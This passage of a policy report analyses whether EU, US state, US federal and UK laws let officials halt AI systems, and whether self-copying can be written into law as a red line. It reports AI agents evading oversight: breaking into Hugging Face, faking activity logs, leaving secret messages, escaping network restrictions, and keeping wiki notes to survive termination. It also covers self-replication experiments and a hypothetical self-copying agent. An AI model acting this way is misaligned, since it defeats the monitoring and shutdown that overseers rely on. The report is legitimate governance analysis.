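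Withdrawal also has limited value if the developer has a replacement ready. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can claim to have shut down one model and moved to another. He suggests restricting models' internet access until the developer fixes the safety problem, which would address the cause more directly.

According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report on an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post.

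### The copied agent under the AI Act

The hospitals' scheduling system is probably not high-risk if it only books appointments, but a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency would be. In December 2026, a national regulator would struggle to find a breach in either case. From December 2027, hospitals using an emergency triage system will have to suspend it and tell the regulator if they have reason to consider that it presents a risk. The confirmed copy at stage B could well be such a reason, but the unexplained transfers at stage A probably would not be.

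The Commission could act against the underlying model sooner, because the developer already sells it in the EU. At stage A it could demand the logs and any earlier tests for self-copying. A panel alert would be harder to justify, since nobody could yet identify a concrete risk.

At stage B, a developer that had signed the Code would have five days to report the copy, even though it had done no harm. The Commission could test the model and, if the tests supported its concern, have the developer block the hospital agents' outside connections. To keep the model off the EU market with an interim order, the Commission would need an apparent breach, such as inadequate security. The escape would be evidence of a breach but wouldn't settle the question, because a determined agent might defeat even the adequate protection that the Act requires.

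The water failure at stage C happens in Britain, so Article 73 would not require a report to a national regulator in the EU. The failure would still strengthen the Commission's case for withdrawing the model from the EU market if limits on outside connections were not enough.

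## What counts as a serious incident under US state AI laws?

By December 2026 California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws that also require developers of frontier AI models to report serious incidents. Unlike the EU AI Act, these laws don't let officials take a model off the market. All three define a "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Most of that definition applies only after someone has been harmed.

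### California's definition

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the figure in the EU AI Act. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

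- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

"Foreseeable and material" sets no minimum probability, but a developer does not have to report a catastrophic risk as an incident merely because it exists. A critical safety incident must be one of the following:

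- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised changes to or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", unless this happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

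In California, deception by an AI model is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before it causes harm. Theft of a model's weights would not qualify on its own, however capable the model. Legislators chose this result by amending the bill to limit some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a California Assembly analysis.

SB 53 protects staff responsible for these risks if they tell the state attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so an engineer may warn the state about a model before the company has any duty to report.

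### Deadlines and penalties

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

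SB 53's 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. If an agent had escaped and was about to cut off a hospital's power, but had not deceived its developer, SB 53 would not require a report until somebody was hurt, even if a death was only hours away.

The attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These large developers must also send the emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The summaries could give an earlier warning than incident reports, but they would be too infrequent to help in an emergency.

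### Why the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside SB 53

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently trying to steal the answers to a test of their hacking abilities. No injury was reported, so only the deception category could apply.

Arnold and Llerena examined the conditions for a serious incident in July 2026. They could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking in a sealed environment, not an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the financial harm was limited.

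On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told state legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported better evidence of deception in the attack, which some 700 agents had joined. They found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

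Faking logs clearly subverts a developer's monitoring. The case for a catastrophic risk was also stronger than it had seemed in July, since SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control among the possible causes of catastrophe. But someone would still have to link this attack to an increased risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The word "demonstrates" also seems to require more than reasonable grounds to believe, which is a high standard when the duty is only to send the state a short form.

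OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, blaming the hack on the company's lack of safeguards (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

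A court might be able to order a developer to stop a practice as well as fine the developer. SB 53 provides only for penalties against developers, but it preserves remedies under other laws, and California's unfair competition law lets the attorney general ask a judge to forbid unlawful business practices. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a developer committed in its framework to suspending any model that escaped, an injunction enforcing that commitment could amount to a halt. However, the developer would have set the condition for that halt and could have chosen a very weak one.

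### What New York removed

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), in June 2025. This first version barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also required them to report the escape of a model's weights, even if nobody had been injured, when the escape gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

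Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's AI safety bill or replace its entire text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. She signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments removed the bar on deployment and replaced the original definition of an incident with California's. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million.

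New York kept its shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting critical safety incidents. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the December agreement quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), so a slow internal investigation could still delay a report.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might use that authority to require fuller reports, but it could not change the statutory definition.

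### Illinois and the federal challenge

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to Capitol News Illinois. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois, unlike the other two states, requires an annual independent audit of each large developer's compliance. An auditor might find weak safeguards before anyone was injured, but could not order the developer to stop using a model.

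President Trump has tried to discourage such laws. In December 2025 he ordered the US attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal grants. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported that by mid-June 2026 the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money under the order. A House draft that month proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but Congress had not enacted an override by early December 2026.

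### The shutdown bill California rejected

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, came closer to creating a power to halt AI systems. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and every copy or modified version under the developer's control. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

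To have an AI system shut down under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to sue over a violation and ask a judge for an injunction. This would have been slower than a minister's order, but a judge would have examined the evidence first. The bill's definition of "full shutdown" excluded copies outside the developer's control, which was a weakness because those copies are the hardest to stop.

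Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting to its applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems, as quoted by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation. Eight members of Congress from California had called the bill's concerns hypothetical. That criticism is hard to maintain after the events of 2026, though the bill might not have prevented them. Wiener told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident. His claim is plausible for the reporting requirement, because the bill's definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The bill's off switch, however, would have been useful only after somebody noticed that an agent had escaped.

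In 2025 a California Assembly committee proposed a much milder rule for SB 53, which would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident. The enacted law does not include even this disclosure requirement.

### Why a reporting trigger makes a poor halt trigger

A law can set a low threshold for reports, because an unnecessary report does little harm, while an unnecessary halt may harm thousands of customers. Yet the state laws set a higher threshold for most reports than would be sensible for disconnecting an escaped agent. Arnold and Llerena complain that developers may need to know how dangerous an incident was before they must report it, although the point of reporting is to find out. They also observe that a disaster large enough to meet the numerical thresholds would hardly need reporting, since everyone would already know about it.

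*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for future policy while avoiding premature rules that might prove ineffective. A report that arrives after two weeks can still provide that evidence, but it would do little to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which the agents carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco.

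Suppose an agent escapes on 1 March, somebody is injured on 10 March and the developer discovers the connection on 20 March. The developer would have to report the incident by 23 March in New York and by 4 April in California, more than a month after the escape. Either report could contain only a date and a few sentences, without logs or test results, so an official would still need more evidence before ordering a halt.

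If a report automatically led to a halt, developers would also have a strong reason not to report. A better law would require early reports of escapes and stolen weights, then let officials demand evidence and make their own finding before ordering a halt. California's governor can separately proclaim a state of emergency when people and property face "extreme peril", and may then commandeer private property. A report under SB 53 could help show that peril, but a proclamation does not require one, and a report alone would not be enough.

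### The copied agent under state law

The table assumes that the developer in the copied-agent example is covered by these laws and that New York's and Illinois's are in force.

| Stage | Definition enacted in California, New York and Illinois | SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| A: unexplained transfers | No report without injury or evidence of deception | Probably no report until there is reason to believe the weights escaped |
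| B: copy running, no harm yet | Report only if the agent deceived its developer and this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk | Report within 72 hours if the escape demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm |
| C: water supply disrupted | Report if the copy caused death or bodily injury, or damage above $1 billion | Report probably already due at stage B |

At stage B, the agent disobeys instructions by copying itself, but it doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. If it had also deleted the record of the transfer, the developer would have a much stronger reason to report. Under the older definitions, the escape of the weights would matter whether or not the agent had hidden it.

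At stage C, the enacted definition would require the developer to report a single illness from water contaminated because of the copy, but, oddly, it might not require a report if a whole city lost its water for a day without injury or enormous damage.

SB 1047 would have been more useful for revealing the escape than for ending it, because its full-shutdown requirement did not cover a copy on someone else's server.

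## What would the halt powers now proposed require?

Officials may learn from reports required by state law that something has gone wrong, but those laws don't let anyone order an AI system to stop. Several proposals in Congress and the British Parliament would, though none is law. Two deal specifically with shutdowns: the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the United States and an amendment on "last-resort powers" in Britain. The US bill requires that an incident has already happened, but some of the incidents it covers are harmless. Under the British amendment, a minister would need only reasonable grounds to believe that an emergency exists, but the emergency must threaten a catastrophe.

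### What counts as an incident under the US bill

The Secretary of Homeland Security could give an order only to a company that offers a covered AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. The House of Representatives text covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. Those prices tend to fall, so an equally capable system could drop below the threshold a few years later. The Secretary would update both definitions every year, but only Congress could change the four kinds of covered incident: sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment of an ability, intention or action from monitoring, loss of control, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

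The bill's examples of loss of control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission. The general test is whether the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill does not define "operator", so it is unclear whether the test covers misuse. If a customer tells a model to attack a bank, the model is pursuing a goal that the customer intended but the developer did not. On a broad reading, every serious misuse would be a loss of control.

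The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, must take place in a controlled environment, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". OpenAI could therefore argue, as it could under California's exception for tests, that the Hugging Face intrusion is excluded. The argument is weak, but the drafters could have ruled it out with one sentence.

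The bill would probably not have authorised the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers had found a way around the safeguards, but neither model had resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or escaped.

### From determination to appeal

Once the Secretary "determines" that a covered incident "has occurred", the Secretary may order the company to suspend one account, close all access, stop inference or shut the system down. The company then has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force during the review. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

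Suppose the Secretary issues an order at noon on 1 March. The company has until noon on 3 March to ask for reconsideration. If it asks at the deadline, it should have an answer by 8 March. It can go to court until 30 April. The bill gives these rights only to the company under the order, so a hospital that lost its scheduling system because of the order could not use them.

A company that disobeys an emergency order faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. At the maximum rate, a company at the $500 million revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue from its models after 25 days. Other breaches carry penalties of up to $2 million a day.

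The bill names no standard of proof. Judges would probably apply the usual American test of whether an agency's decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", under which the agency must have considered the relevant evidence and explained itself rationally. That test doesn't settle whether the Secretary must think an incident more likely than not. Elsewhere, the bill lets the Secretary refer a company to the Attorney General on the *belief* that it has broken the law or is about to. From that wording, a court could infer that "determines" requires more than belief, and that "has occurred" rules out a prediction.

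### Credible risk supports preparation, not an order

The bill mentions "evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident" only in its provisions on preparation. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to make rules requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to take milder steps when there is a credible risk, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version.

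These rules would require companies to have the technical means to take such steps, but would not let the Secretary order a company to use them. If testers found that a model would probably sabotage its own shutdown, the Secretary could make sure the developer had a way to slow the model down, but could not order the slowdown until something happened outside the test.

The testing exclusion has a good purpose, because developers would test less if every alarming result could get a product halted. But the best early evidence is likely to come from tests, and the bill gives the Secretary no other way to act on it.

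### Britain's "last-resort powers"

Alex Sobel proposed his clause as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that updates Britain's security rules for essential services and brings large data centres under them. Eleven other MPs from several parties supported it. The text, in the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), provides that ministers "may" make regulations giving a Secretary of State a halt power. A government that disliked the idea could leave the power uncreated by never making the regulations.

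If ministers did make the regulations, the Secretary of State could order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in an "AI security or operational emergency". The Secretary of State would need "reasonable grounds to believe" all of the following:

- one or more relevant computer networks or systems, broadly those of essential services and their main digital suppliers, have suffered a security or operational compromise;
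- the use or operation of an AI system caused or contributed to the compromise;
- the compromise carries a "reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

A minister could therefore act before the catastrophe and without being sure of the compromise. "Reasonable likelihood" is probably a lower threshold than "more likely than not". In *Sivakumaran* (1988), an asylum case, the House of Lords chose the lower test, accepting that a "reasonable degree of likelihood" of persecution was enough. On that approach, a one-in-five chance of a power cut across a region might well be enough.

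The causal test is also loose, because the AI system need only have contributed to the compromise and need not have acted autonomously. If criminals used a chatbot to write the email that got them into a power company's network, the chatbot arguably contributed. The US bill would clearly cover that misuse only if the model's conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

NC12 is much narrower about which AI systems can cause an emergency. They must be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. An unreleased model in training would not qualify, even if it had broken into the electricity grid. In Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued that the amendment would also help if somebody were developing superintelligent AI in Britain. The wording supports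 that only if the developer had already released the system. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* stresses that the clause could be the first law to define superintelligence. But the definition only describes a topic for ministers' six-monthly reports to Parliament and is not part of the trigger.

The Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate, but the order would not need either House's approval and would not expire. A data centre would need to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before it could reopen. The US bill has no rule on when a system may restart.

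The amendment's provisions on enforcement and appeal are flawed. Breaking the rules on preparing for a shutdown is an offence, but the amendment doesn't expressly make it an offence to ignore the shutdown order. The High Court's wide power to vary or cancel the government's action, or to award compensation, also applies to enforcement against companies suspected of breaking the preparation rules. So a company challenging the shutdown order itself might have only ordinary judicial review.

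### The version in the House of Lords

MPs debated new clauses on 16 June 2026, as Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records, and the Bill went to the Lords without Sobel's. Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding then proposed a revised version, published in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The revised version would extend the duties to AI companies as well as data centres, and breaking them would carry up to two years in prison.

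The peers also partly filled the gap over unreleased systems. In their version, the system behind the compromise may be one "operating from data centres or deployed on a substantial scale", so an unreleased model could count as the cause of an emergency. But the list of things a minister may shut down still covers only data centres and AI systems "deployed on a substantial scale". To stop an unreleased model, the minister would have to close the whole data centre, unless a court accepted that the power to close a data centre includes the power to close part of it.

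Clement-Jones also proposed letting the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, suspend a frontier system that fails to meet its safety standards. The system's capabilities would have to pose a "material risk" to the security or resilience of essential services. The proposal would let officials act on test results alone, which neither NC12 nor the US bill allows.

### What the British government wants instead

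The government rejected a kill switch in September because dangerous models would remain available abroad. The clause can still go forward, but the government's opposition makes it unlikely to become law, according to the BBC report that Slashdot excerpted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access to a model "will do little to protect you", because superintelligent systems built in America would still overwhelm Britain.

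Yet the government's own Bill contains powers with a lower threshold. Clause 43 lets a Secretary of State give directions to regulated companies, including large data centres, to deal with a risk to national security. In August the government proposed adding "vendor-related directions". *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that these could include a ban on buying from risky suppliers. Under the text in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), a minister would only have to consider that a risk to national security "arises or could arise" from an organisation's use of another company's goods or services, and that the direction is necessary and proportionate.

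With such a direction, a minister could make a water company disable an AI model before the model had done anything wrong. The minister would normally have to consult both companies first, but could skip this for reasons of national security. The minister could also order them to keep the direction secret. The power resembles the vendor directions that already apply to telecoms companies, but it would cover essential services generally. It would stop particular organisations from using a model, but would not make the developer withdraw it.

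On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the Bill could deal better with loss of control, for instance through reports of near misses. A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it understand and prevent AI security incidents, with detailed rules to follow after consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Neither account mentions a power to shut a system down, but inspections could supply the evidence a minister would need before using clause 43.

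In October the Bill was still in the Lords, where peers had been examining it in Grand Committee. That committee takes no votes, so a single objection blocks an amendment. The peers' last-resort clause would therefore need a majority at a later stage if the government opposed it.

### Wider bills in Congress

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties, on the same day that Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the act came from a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the state laws, that draft defined a "critical safety incident" without requiring actual harm, but it left out a model's deception of its developer, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The definition would therefore probably have covered a theft of model weights that hurt nobody, but not an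 agent that only falsified its logs.

By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and two rival proposals had appeared. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They differ in when the government would step in:

| Proposal | Main point of intervention | Status |
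|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government could block a dangerous model, but the Act sets no binding federal safety standards | Bill |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Schiff) | Before release: an advanced model would need approval | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | During development: government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
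| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Senator Sanders and Representative Casar) | Once a system is superintelligent or has one of the listed "precursor" traits | Bill |

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a model stays in use until the Secretary determines that an incident has occurred, even if the evidence is unclear. An approval requirement like the one in the MONITOR Act could keep such a model off the market. But it would help only with unreleased models, so the government would still need another power for a model that became dangerous after release.

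The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would not require an incident, because it prohibits a type of system. Its effect depends heavily on its list of precursor traits, and Reason has argued that the Act would criminalise AI that already exists. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so it would be slow to help in an emergency.

### False alarms, lost services and copies abroad

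In Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company, supports a shutdown law in principle but objects, among other things, that nobody has said who decides, how fast, or what happens when a false alarm shuts down something critical. The US bill does say who decides, but it sets no deadline for the decision and provides no compensation for a mistake.

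False alarms could be common because the concealment category is broad. A model that carried out a million tasks a day and hid a step from its monitor in one of every 100,000 would produce ten covered incidents a day, and the developer would have to report each within 15 days. The Secretary would surely not shut the model down over most of them. But then the trigger would hardly limit the power, and companies would have to rely on the Secretary's restraint.

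Lieu and Moran propose a graduated response, in which the measure matches the severity of the incident. That helps with minor incidents, but the wording gives essential services less protection. The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules on preparation, but an emergency order need only be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. That test doesn't mention the harm the shutdown itself might do, though judges would probably expect the Secretary to consider it anyway. In Britain, NC12 has no proportionality test of its own, so a company would have to rely on human rights law.

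Marlin also warns that a shutdown button at every major AI company would attract people who wanted to steal it or fake an order. The British amendment partly addresses this risk by requiring secure communication channels and regular exercises. The US bill leaves the details to the Secretary's rules and to voluntary standards.

The hardest objection is that criminals can run open or foreign copies that no US or British order can reach. Miotti replies that Britain is not truly sovereign if it can't act against an AI threat on its own soil. Supporters of the US bill point out that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their own systems. Both are good reasons to have a halt power, but it still would not stop every copy. Sobel's comparison of superintelligent AI with a nuclear strike, which ControlAI quotes, therefore implies more protection than his amendment could provide.

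### The copied agent under the two proposals

| Stage | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 | Lords version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unexplained transfers | No order, because a thief or a faulty backup could explain the logs | No sign of a compromise at a British essential service | Same as NC12 |
| B: copy running, no harm yet | Trigger met, because the escape is a loss of control | Probably not met, because nobody uses the copy | Met only if the copy has compromised an essential system and a catastrophe is reasonably likely |
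| C: water supply disrupted | Already met at stage B | Doubtful for the same reason | Met if the disruption is large or could well become so |

The Secretary could subpoena the developer's logs at stage A. If the logs showed that people had stolen the weights, the escape would no longer look like a covered incident, because the bill covers a system gaining access to its own weights but not a person stealing them.

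At stage B the US trigger is easily met, but the order would go to the developer, which could not switch off a machine belonging to the British hosting company. The Secretary could make the developer shut down its own service or stop its other agents from reaching outside servers, which might prevent a second escape. Even if the copy were in Virginia, the Secretary could give the hosting company an order only if it also earned $500 million from selling advanced AI.

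NC12 has the opposite weakness. A British minister could give orders to the data centre, but the copy serves no customers, so it does not meet the amendment's definition of a deployed system. The minister might argue that the "AI system" is the developer's model, not this copy. That would help only if the model had many users in Britain or served essential services there, but the developer's known customers are in America and the European Union.

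The Lords version would cover the copy at stage C, but the minister might have to close the whole data centre to stop it. The Lords version is less certain to apply at stage B. An agent that broke into the hosting company's systems compromised them, but one that rented the servers in the ordinary way may not have compromised anything.

Clause 43 would probably be more useful at stage B than either version of the last-resort powers, if the data centre were large enough for the Bill to cover it. A minister who saw a risk to national security could direct the data centre to isolate the one server, without having to show that a catastrophe was reasonably likely. Until the Bill becomes law, the minister would have to use an older power, such as a national security notice.

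## Can behaviours such as self-copying be written into law as triggers?

A halt power that applies only after deaths or financial losses may come too late for an AI system that spreads. An official who learns of the first copy may need only one server disconnected, but no single order can stop copies running in several countries. Campaigners therefore want governments to agree on red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities whose appearance alone would require intervention. Self-copying is a common example. A copy either exists or doesn't, but self-copying is still difficult to define in a way that excludes ordinary computing.

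### From Beijing to the United Nations

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and proposed several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, led by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, took up the idea at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people had signed it by its launch, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at the largest AI companies, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The call asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. The organisers give self-replication as a possible red line, along with systems that people can't immediately terminate if they lose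 control of them. But they endorse no particular list and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

Some supporters want more than a halt power. Fast Company's *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (2025) describes the aim as requiring independently verified proof, in advance, that a system won't cross a red line. This would place a heavy burden on the developer, since no test can show that a model will never do something. OpenAI accepts a milder version. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration.

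Official responses have been supportive but vague. UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed red lines in 2025. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, he said any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have discussed the need for guardrails on AI. By early December 2026, governments had not concluded the agreement the campaign wanted.

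Two leading companies had meanwhile given self-replication less weight in their own rules. Anthropic's safety policy once included autonomous replication among the capability thresholds that required stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version removed it. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects whether a model can be released. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes both changes, which came as models' measured ability to self-replicate was rising quickly.

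### What evaluations have measured

An evaluation can measure whether a model is able to copy itself when told to, or whether it tries to without being told, and most of the figures concern ability.

In 2025 researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a benchmark that divides replication into obtaining resources, extracting the model's weights, setting up a copy and keeping it running. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The researchers tested each skill separately, so a high score did not mean that the model could complete the whole process.

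In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two models with downloadable weights had copied themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials. Their paper's title announced that AI had crossed the "self-replicating red line". The claim is contested because the researchers had told the agents to replicate and given them access to the files and the destination, which makes the copying much closer to installing software than to escaping.

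Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade answered part of that objection by requiring the agents to break into the destination first. They counted a run as successful only if the new copy answered requests. Agents sometimes refused the task, so the success rate depends on whether refusals count as failures.

| Model | Successes when the agent did not refuse | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|
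| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (downloadable) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (downloadable) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The Qwen models copied themselves, while the Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because their own were out of reach on their developers' servers. In a separate experiment, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada with a single instruction and spread in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment.

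The conditions were easy because each target had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, and the agent knew its address. An agent acting alone would also have to find a poorly defended server with a powerful enough graphics processor, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle. And the agents were following instructions. The AI Security Institute found that success on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, but it recorded no spontaneous attempts. Other researchers have seen models try to copy themselves in scenarios designed to provoke it, such as when a model is told it will be replaced.

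These results make a capability-based red line hard to use as a halt trigger. The *Global Call*'s example would prohibit deploying systems "capable of" replicating without authorisation. Models that anyone can download already meet that description, at least against weak targets, so officials could invoke the power against many models at once, with no legal basis for choosing among them. A trigger based on behaviour would apply to far fewer systems.

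The disadvantage is that officials must wait for the first unauthorised copy, and may then have little time to act. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy made one more each hour, one copy would become 1,024 in ten hours. Actual spread would be much slower, because attempts fail and suitable servers are scarce, but companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion.

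### Which of the 2026 incidents would count?

A red line against self-copying would probably have caught none of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in autumn 2026.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had meant the agent to work from a stored copy of the web. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

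OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had used a public German wiki to exchange messages and store notes. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the agents discussed preserving information in case individual agents were terminated. When the wiki's administrator began deleting pages alphabetically, one agent made a backup whose name began with "ZZZ". The agents had not copied a model, but a later agent could have read the notes and continued the work. A definition of self-copying limited to model weights would miss this, while one that covered saved information would apply to every agent that keeps a to-do list.

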